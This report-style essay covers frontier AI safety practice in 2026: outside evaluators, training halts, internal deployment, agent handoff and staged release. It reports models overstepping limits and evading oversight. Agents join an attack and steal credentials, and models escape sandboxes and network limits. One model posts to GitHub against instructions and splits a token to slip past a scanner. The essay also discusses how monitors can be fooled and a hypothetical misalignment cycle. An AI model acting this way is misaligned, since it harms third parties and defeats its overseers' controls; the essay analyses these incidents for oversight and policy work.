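The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful when agents share a flaw or talk to each other. If the 1,000 trials consist of 20 groups of 50, and all the agents in a group behave alike, the company has only 20 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 14%. Such correlated behavior is a realistic concern, because in July more than 90% of the agents active on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face.

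Even the 0.3% applies to the large run only if the larger model behaves like the small one. Astra, for example, was far better than Sol at controlling its reasoning text, so staff who had tested only Sol would have underestimated this ability in Astra. A model can also change during the run, since RL is meant to change its behaviour.

Several layers of protection make the problem more manageable. If the sandbox fails once in a thousand attempts, 30 agents get out over the 30,000 attempts that the small test allows. If the monitor misses one escape in a hundred, the company should expect 0.3 unnoticed escapes over the whole run. Staff can test failure rates of this size, because 3,000 failed attacks on the sandbox and 300 detected escapes would support them at the 95% level.

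This arithmetic depends on the layers failing independently. An agent clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be able to evade the monitor, and a single flaw in the research system could disable both. A safety case therefore needs someone to look for ways several safeguards could fail together.

### Outside evaluators

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They found a weakness of this kind, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security limits and use all of a user's permissions. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify this.

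The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, so they could find problems that an external test would probably have missed. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the researchers were not free to say if it had.

In September, Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement, with evaluators embedded in every frontier company. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would have continuing access similar to an employee's, report incidents, assess training pipelines as well as finished models, and check whether a company follows its stated safety practices. Altman pledged to match this.

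OpenAI's agreements of 16 November begin with narrower projects. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR can choose its priorities within that run and sample checkpoints, training attempts and monitoring records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a further METR assessment of the monitors, but METR and OpenAI have agreed to it only provisionally and have not settled its scope.

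Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. As thezvi set out, they will test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not tried it when staff used them internally.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

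These claims resemble the steps of a safety case, and having an outsider check each one is useful. If the first were false, for instance, good test results would be much less reassuring. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the missing material limits its conclusions.

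The remaining agreements are with Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compared its arrangement to contract work.

He also listed several ways the projects fall short of employee-level access. They are temporary, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the first purpose Amodei gave for embedded evaluators. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and wanted to analyse internal incidents, but its first project covers a single run. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish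 it independently.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week there, auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them much more. The three may have their own reasons to criticise OpenAI, but the published limits support their complaint that auditors get less access than Altman promised.

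According to The Straits Times, companies fear that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. This fear is legitimate, and it justifies restricting access to a training recipe or a new architecture. It is a weaker reason to stop evaluators from checking whether staff paused a run when the rules required it, since evaluators could do that with alert records and approval documents.

The evaluators report what they find, but OpenAI's managers hold the vetoes over a training run. METR's work on the largest run could still influence whether it continues if OpenAI acts on the findings before the run ends.

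### The halts of 2026

Three times in 2026, a frontier company disclosed that it had stopped or postponed a large training run for safety reasons. OpenAI announced the first halt on 18 August. It had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) linked the pause to the Hugging Face attack and the first evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level.

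OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, and the company's August statement did not specify a measurable result that would end the hold. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, and classified Astra as Critical four days later.

Read literally, the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, when OpenAI knew only that Astra might be at that level, it partially halted development, exempting work that already met its new security requirements. OpenAI could reasonably argue that those requirements were the safeguards the framework required. Outsiders still can't easily tell whether OpenAI met its own standard or adjusted the standard to what it could do by the end of the month.

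On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The August review had not made the company's training environment secure, whether or not the agent belonged to the run that OpenAI had held back. However, the monitors detected the incident, and OpenAI halted the training and testing of its strongest models for 11 days instead of stopping only the run that had failed.

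OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the company's own models attacked its new offline training environment and found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI is much better off finding these flaws itself, but the results suggest that another clean review would be weak evidence that none remain.

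According to InfoCom, OpenAI later said that the halt had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In a separate decision in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests, but it kept the base model, the most expensive part of the work, and hopes to use it for further RL.

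On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the alignment of its models. Lotz said the security work was meant to protect the model's weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

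This was a better time to stop than the middle of a run, because there were no weights yet to steal and Anthropic could still change the training recipe. But METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a six-week delay lost as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025.

Outsiders know about the delay only from Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody else saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training begins, and that Anthropic alone will judge whether its security is good enough. Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. Because a false statement there could have legal consequences, even Tech Trenches, which is sceptical of the company, believes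 that Anthropic changed something in its schedule. An embedded evaluator who could see the schedule and the reasons for changing it would be able to verify the delay.

### Why smaller experiments continued

Anthropic postponed one pre-training run but continued its smaller-scale research, just as OpenAI continued smaller runs in August. Exempting small experiments makes sense where the main risk is theft, because they don't produce the powerful weights that Anthropic needs better security to protect. Anthropic also needs experiments to improve alignment before January, and if it had stopped all research, it would have restarted six weeks later with little new evidence.

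Both companies evidently treat the large run as the commitment and most of the work around it as exploratory. That is reasonable for small pre-training experiments. RL is more complicated because even a short experiment may use an Astra-class model. Such an experiment is less likely than a long run to cause an incident only because it involves fewer attempts.

OpenAI also changed the scope of its pauses within a few weeks. The two-week pause in August covered models intended for deployment, although the model that did most of the damage in July was for research only. OpenAI had separately imposed emergency restrictions on its research clusters in July. The September halt applied to the most capable models in training and testing. That scope matches the danger more closely, because an agent can reach the internet through a faulty network whether or not the company plans to sell the model.

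Anthropic is trying out a rule that, after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research is exempt. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic itself decides which research falls into which category. The distinction is sometimes unclear. A grader that catches more cheating makes RL safer, but it also makes RL better at teaching real skills, so the same experiment could count as either safety or capabilities research.

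Some critics care less about the size and purpose of the experiment than about who bears the risk. According to Sean Heelan, a security researcher quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's position is that RL must go ahead and the company will try to minimise incidents. He thinks a company should have to guarantee, before it trains at all, that it won't interfere with anyone else's systems, and that the difficulty of doing so is the company's problem. Given the arithmetic of clean trials, OpenAI could hardly guarantee this for a frontier RL run, but it could come close for a small model that has no tools.

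thezvi would accept some risk of interference if the possible damage were well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay. He would not extend this to damage without a clear upper limit. For an experiment with a model like Astra, a short run and a small budget don't provide that limit, because a single agent that gets out could do damage far beyond the cost of the experiment.

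## Use of unreleased models inside the company

While OpenAI and Anthropic held back large training runs in 2026, their staff kept working with models that were already trained. Such internal deployment can start months before a model is released.

Employees now give the model tasks that nobody designed as tests. It edits the company's real code, often with the permissions of the employee who started it, and can access messages and infrastructure that would be out of reach in a sandbox. Unlike a test, which ends after a fixed set of tasks, internal use can continue indefinitely. An employee using the model to fix a program also has less reason than a tester to look for odd behaviour.

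Outside scrutiny of a model often starts only at release, when the company publishes a report on it and customers and researchers begin to find faults the company missed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that these reports cover individual models at release, not how a company uses models in its own research. A model may therefore have wide access to a company's systems while hardly anyone outside knows it exists.

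A company can release a model to its staff in stages, as it can with customers. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic had limited full internal deployment of one frontier model until it had done more testing.

### Two definitions of internal deployment

Definitions of internal deployment usually depend on who can use the model. Stix and colleagues (2025), for example, define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite this definition in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* but prefer one based on what the model does. They consider a model internally deployed if it performs privileged tasks, which materially shape the company's AI research, development or infrastructure. Examples are writing research code,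 generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the systems that run them.

The definitions disagree about some simple cases:

| Example | Internal deployment by exclusive use? | Internal deployment by privileged tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model writes code for the next training run | Yes | Yes |
| A released model writes the same code | No | Yes |
| An unreleased model drafts press releases | Yes | No |

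Under the exclusive-use definition, a model no longer counts as internally deployed once customers get it, even if its work and permissions inside the company stay the same. That is an odd point at which to end oversight. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was already available to customers when it took part in the July attack on Hugging Face.

The privileged-task definition also leaves out some models that pose risks. A model that drafts press releases may be able to read confidential messages, and its weights are as valuable to a thief as those of a model that writes training code. A rule on internal use would be safer if it covered any model that met either definition.

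### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic reviewed the model before giving them access, so it treated the start of internal use as a separate checkpoint.

Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Internal deployment therefore overlapped with development, and a rule written for one stage could easily fail to cover what was happening in the other.

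General release took much longer. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, when only a limited group of outsiders had access, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. But Anthropic's own researchers could use the model during that time. Charnock and colleagues report a self-reported figure from Anthropic that staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. If that is even roughly right, a company that holds a model back from customers loses sales but still has the model's help in research.

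### OpenAI's long-running model

Internal use can reveal dangerous behaviour that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this happening with a model built to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to a limited number of staff and monitored what it did.

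In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to lower the learning rate towards the end of training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and submitted its work to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them.

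OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and went on to set several records with it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest, also used the method and credited the source. The method was a better learning-rate schedule, which is harmless, but closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if the model had published confidential code or a working attack.

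In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the software that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and joined them while the program was running, so the scanner could not detect the whole string. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A system that checked actions one at a time could have approved each step.

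Simple arithmetic helps explain why short tests miss such behaviour. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of doing something seriously unwanted in any hour of work. If staff test it in 100 separate one-hour sessions, they have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). If the model then works on tasks that each run for a full week without stopping, the chance of at least one such act is about 15% per task (1 − 0.999^168). The real risk probably varies from hour to hour. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, so the hourly risk may rise as the work goes on.

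After these failures, OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of the work and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

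OpenAI then tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI did not report what share they caught. The model also did not necessarily attempt the same thing in each replay, because its behaviour is partly random and OpenAI could not perfectly recreate the original conditions.

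The misses illustrate what "low severity" meant. In one, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines, and failed. In another, it tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. Both outcomes were minor, partly because of luck.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is more informative than the replay because staff were using the model for new work, but OpenAI relied largely on its own monitoring to detect any circumvention.

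OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the day its staff connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. It had evidently learned something about persistent models from its staff using one, but had not yet applied that lesson to the unmonitored test behind the attack.

### How current models help build the next ones

A model that is already in use does much of the work on its successor. Internal use therefore overlaps with exploratory research, though descriptions of AI development usually put research at the beginning and internal use near the end. Pistillo and colleagues describe agents that write research code, generate and filter pre-training data, and supply the reward signal in later training. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI has said that its research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex.

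When a company lets its researchers use a new model, it is also deciding which model will help design and test the next one. Even experiments on tiny models can depend on this decision. Any unwanted trait in the new model could also pass to its successor through the training data.

The loop continued even though Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run. Rojas quotes Amodei as saying smaller-scale internal research will let the company make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

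Anthropic is giving AI systems a growing share of its development work. The company's *When AI builds itself* says this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a system could design and develop its own successor with no human help. Anthropic says it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

Most of the available figures come from the companies themselves:

| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
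|---|---|---|
| Code added to Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | More than 90% (November 2026) | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% (August 2026), up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time | About 30,000 (August 2026) | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Agent workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | 5.7 (November 2026) | OpenAI, self-reported |
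| Speed at which Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks | About twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's data |

OpenAI's figure was 3.1 in mid-August and rose by more than 80% over about the next three months. But a rise in agent workdays is weak evidence of faster research, because agents can write a lot of code that nobody needs. Pistillo and colleagues make the same criticism of counting lines or shares of code.

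Anthropic uses "leads" to mean that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct and approve the result. At the level below, "AI collaborates", Claude does large parts of the task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work is at that level or higher, but Anthropic says that Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the research it measured.

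METR's estimate is the most independent of these figures. Its researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, and they believed that AI assistance explained much of the faster progress. Pistillo and colleagues note that most of the decisive evidence in METR's published assessment was redacted. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement without checking the data behind it. METR had also planned to verify how much compute Anthropic gave to safety work, but that check was dropped partway through.

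The claim of a fourfold gain in productivity and METR's estimate of a doubling in speed can both be roughly right. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original work that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI makes two-thirds of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 of the original time. This is only an illustration, since METR measured progress over a period in which compute and methods also changed.

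Amodei (2026) went further than METR in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He runs one of the companies concerned, so he has better access to the evidence than most people, but he also has commercial reasons to describe his products as powerful.

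### What "handoff" means

Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, use "handoff" for the gradual delegation of all AI research and development to internally deployed agents, including decisions about safety and deployment. Handoff is complete when no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of the work. They divide it into three parts:

- **Work:** agents write the code, prepare the data and run the experiments.
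- **Review:** agents monitor other agents and check the quality of their results.
- **Decisions:** agents choose what to research and approve consequential steps, such as a large training run or a deployment.

A company under pressure to move faster has a strong incentive to keep taking people out of the process, because human steps become the slowest part. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. At that rate, doubling Claude's speed would save 10 minutes in a 100-minute session, while halving the wait for people would save 40.

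#### Review by people

Agents already do most of the review. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, which is one or two in every thousand and implies a weekly total of 50 million to 100 million. People read about 50 of them, or one in every one to two million. OpenAI's figures imply that between one and ten in every 100,000 of its internal coding sessions went to people for review.

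Such low rates of human review would be acceptable if the monitors reliably picked out the right cases, but outsiders don't know whether they do. Apollo has tested monitors at both companies by planting failures in real agent activity. Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable public test of the people who review the cases that monitors flag, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated this review or the AI summaries that people read.

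A review process can miss many dangerous sessions even with a good monitor. Suppose the monitor flags 95% of dangerous sessions, an automated filter forwards 80% of those to a person, and the person recognises 90% of the ones they see. The person would then correctly identify only 68% of all dangerous sessions (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9). Pistillo and colleagues want companies to plant flaws throughout their agents' activity and report how many get past both the monitors and the people. Airports test their screeners similarly, by adding images of fictitious weapons to live X-ray feeds.

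They also propose measuring the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a fix. The OpenAI incident of 20 September shows why the last interval matters. A person began reviewing the alert within minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until 2.5 hours later. The agents in July had needed far less time than that to steal and share credentials.

An incident that sets off many flags can also overload human review. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flagged transcripts would take 100 weeks to read. A company would surely bring in more reviewers during an emergency, but they would need to understand the work well enough to judge it.

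#### Decisions by people

Handoff has advanced least in decision-making. Pistillo and colleagues found that people still set the broad direction of research and make the most consequential decisions. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

The 26% of work that Claude leads is not enough to support the claim in the paper's summary that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions. People approve the results of that work, and the figure doesn't show how much of it concerns safety or deployment. The paper's prediction that handoff will be complete between 2027 and 2028 also rests on the companies' own expectations.

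Human approval may be a weak check if AI agents prepare all the options. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They suggest giving managers deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many the managers reject. They also want companies to list the decisions that only people may make, which could include large training runs, internal deployments and any weakening of agent monitoring. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions, but has not yet said which ones.

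The worst outcome they describe is a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned agent with a role in research could influence its successor's training and sabotage the tests that would reveal the problem. The company would then deploy a more capable model with the same flaw, which would help build the next one. This is a hypothesis, and no known incident in 2026 involved a model deliberately doing this to its successor. It is still a reason to have people, or at least a model from an unrelated family, check the tests a company uses to approve a new model.

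### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic has a rule that keeps a new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days, to try to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Safety research is exempt, so safety teams should have time to find problems before the model has any influence on its successor.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that he recommended 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. He argued that even a short delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

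The effect depends on how much work the company can do in the meantime. Suppose it takes 90 days to develop a model with the help of the previous one, and nobody can begin until the wait ends. A 14-day wait then adds 14/90, or about 16%. In reality, researchers would carry on with an older model. If the older model gets the work done at a fraction f of the new one's speed, a wait of w days delays the next model by only w × (1 − f) days. The last column below assumes that the older model is half as fast:

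| Wait | Length of cycle with no overlapping work | Added time with no overlapping work | Added time if an older model continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 104 days | 16% | 8% |
| 60 days | 150 days | 67% | 33% |
| 90 days | 180 days | 100% | 50% |

Work at Anthropic clearly overlaps, since the company released new Claude models in September, October and November 2026, so the real delay from a 14-day wait is probably small. The formula also shows that the rule slows development most when the new model is much better at research than the old one. This is an advantage, because that is when the company most needs time to examine the new model.

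The exemption for safety work is sensible, but it is hard to police while Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Tech Trenches compares the rule to a file of written instructions for a coding agent, which the agent can ignore. A technical control would block the action. Anthropic could enforce the rule more firmly by blocking the new model from capabilities research jobs, though someone would still have to label each job honestly.

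The start date of the 14-day wait also matters. Mythos Preview was in wide internal use during the later stages of its development. If the wait starts only when training is complete, researchers could use a late checkpoint for capabilities research before then. A rule meant to break the loop would have to cover late checkpoints as well as the finished model.

A fixed wait also ends whether or not anyone has found a problem. It would be more useful alongside a condition like the one Anthropic applied when it limited a model's internal deployment until the company had done more testing.

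### Secrecy, power and disclosure

METR's argument that models can be dangerous before release supports careful testing before staff get wide access. It does not give a company much reason to release a worrying model sooner, because release would add users and opportunities for misuse. A company that took the argument seriously might keep such a model internal for a long time.

Critics of long internal-only periods worry that governments can't prepare for an ability they don't know about, and that in the meantime a few people at one company have sole use of it. Charnock and colleagues list concentration of power within companies and misuse by insiders among the risks of internal deployment. The company's advantage could grow if the model speeds up research there. Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry expectation that an early lead could become "a durable lead in AI itself".

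Early release isn't an obvious remedy, because it would give criminals, as well as governments and rival companies, a model that can break into well-protected systems. The disagreement depends largely on whether outsiders can find out what a model does without being able to use it. Anthropic's handling of Mythos suggests that they partly can. Charnock and colleagues note that the company published detailed benchmark results and disclosed a significant increase in cyber capabilities before releasing the model. This reduced the secrecy but did much less to reduce the concentration of power, because the people who had the model could still use it as they liked.

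Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose four kinds of information about the models they use internally:

- **Capabilities:** how the models compare with released ones, and how they score on a few public tests of AI research and software engineering
- **Usage:** what work they do, how long they run without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
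- **Safeguards:** what protections are in place and how the company has tested them
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses are forbidden and how the company responds to worrying behaviour

It would be especially useful to know what share of training changes an expert reviews, because this shows how much control people still have over what goes into the next model. Test scores are likely to become less informative as the strongest models approach the maximum score.

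Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this confidential. Details about compute or an unannounced model could help competitors or prompt them to speed up their own research. A description of the safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around them. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts. This is a reasonable compromise, although the public then has to trust those experts to notice problems and act on them.

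Written disclosures also can't replace direct access. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic didn't know about and so could not have disclosed.

Amodei's proposed legislation would go beyond disclosure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators and limits on recursive self-improvement among the legislation's principles. According to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur), companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and regulators could block either step if the risks were unacceptable. This power would address METR's concern more directly than a report after the fact, and would also limit what a company could do with a model that nobody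 else had.

Charnock and colleagues would have companies report benchmark scores after each major internal model update or every 90 days, whichever came first. California already requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. But the six weeks for which Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its announcement could fall entirely between two summaries. To be sure of learning about such a model before its announcement, a regulator would need to be told when staff first got access.

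## Staged release to outside users

Once a company releases a model, its developers don't know most of the people using it. Some will use it in ways no employee thought of, and a few will try to do harm with it. In a staged release, the company gives outsiders access in steps and uses what it learns at each step to decide whether to take the next. Its ability to fix problems along the way depends on what it has already released.

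### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It had trained four versions of different sizes but published only the smallest, because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how the rest followed over nine months:

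| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release |
| November | About 1.5 billion | An updated report |

Each version was roughly two to three times as large as the one before, and larger versions tended to write more reliably, so OpenAI could see what people did with a weak model before deciding whether to release a stronger one. The sample texts let outsiders work on detecting the largest model's writing six months before they could download the model. OpenAI also worked with four research groups, which used the model under a legal agreement or through a controlled interface. One of them, at Cornell University, found that as the model grew, its text became harder for people to detect by smaller and smaller amounts,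 which made the later releases easier to justify.

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and OpenAI attributed their interest to press coverage of its own announcement. The findings were reassuring about amateurs but much weaker evidence about criminal groups and government agencies, which do not plan their work on public forums. OpenAI considered these groups the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse the model.

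Critics objected from the start. Anima Anandkumar, an AI researcher then at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the danger and making it hard for other scientists to reproduce the work. Others soon showed that withholding GPT-2 had limited effect. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to prove that they could. A student at the Technical University of Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing after talking to researchers. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer workable, since motivated people could reproduce the results anyway.

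In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi calls GPT-2 harmless in retrospect but considers the worry reasonable at the time, because OpenAI didn't know what it had. The outcome doesn't show whether the staging prevented anything, since releasing a harmless model all at once would have gone just as well.

### Forms of staging

Because OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, it could not withdraw a version after release, only withhold the next one. Frontier companies now mostly keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model, which gives them more ways to release it in stages.

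| Form | What the company can learn | What it can still reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model first | How people use and misuse a weaker version | The plan to release larger versions, and the small one too if it runs on the company's servers |
| Few users first | Which faults appear in real work, at least among the people it chose | Everyone's access, at any time |
| Restricted functions | What people ask for, and how they try to get round the restriction | The restriction itself, which it can tighten or loosen without retraining |
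| Vetted access for sensitive uses | What skilled people can achieve with the full model | Any organisation's access, but not what that organisation has already found |
| Open weights | Only what users choose to make public | Nothing |

Anthropic combines several of these forms in its Claude models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but its classifiers (programs that sort requests by risk) block high-risk security tasks, such as writing attack code, and most biology research. An older, weaker Claude model answers the blocked requests. Organisations that need the blocked abilities can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for security work and the life sciences. Some business customers can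 use Mythos without verification, but only inside a product that scans code for flaws, so Anthropic limits the task instead of checking the customer.

Restricting functions also blocks some honest users, because a classifier can't always tell a security researcher from a thief. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, with blocks down about 60% on security requests and about 40% on biology requests. If these were the only two kinds of block, the 55% overall drop implies that about three-quarters of the old blocks were on security requests. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If that is right, most of the requests Fable 5.2 no longer blocks were harmless.

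The dangerous abilities are still in Fable's weights, so its safety depends on the classifiers. A company can repair the classifiers the same day it discovers a way around them, but what it discovers depends on the records it keeps. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Some security customers are exempt, and Anthropic is preparing a system to monitor records kept in the customer's own infrastructure.

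A company can also cut off hosted access quickly. Claude Mythos 5 became unavailable during US export controls, and Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations once the government approved. But a customer who used the model to find a security flaw still knows about the flaw after losing access, and one who saved many of the model's answers can train another model on them. Anthropic is trying to prevent that kind of copying.

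A developer cannot make such corrections after publishing a model's weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards and keep a copy permanently. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is therefore clearly a safety-critical commitment. A company can also lose control of when the weights become public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. It also estimates that substantial research on a system's effects on society takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years, so Stability AI had little time to learn from the hosted service before the leak.

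### Restricted, shelved and held releases in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, the model could find and exploit zero-day flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Zero-day flaws are ones the software's makers don't yet know about, so no fix exists. General release would have let any paying customer find such flaws, giving attackers a great advantage.

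Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model only for security work. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use. It restricted access in this way to give defenders a head start. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the company as expecting such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

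By early June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, or about 200 each. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. The number of flaws found is good evidence that the model was as capable as Anthropic claimed, but weaker evidence that the head start worked, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

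A senior engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that each round of work with a new Claude model had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had found across the two scanning campaigns. A well-staffed project can evidently make good use of early access, but it seems to need a new head start with each stronger model.

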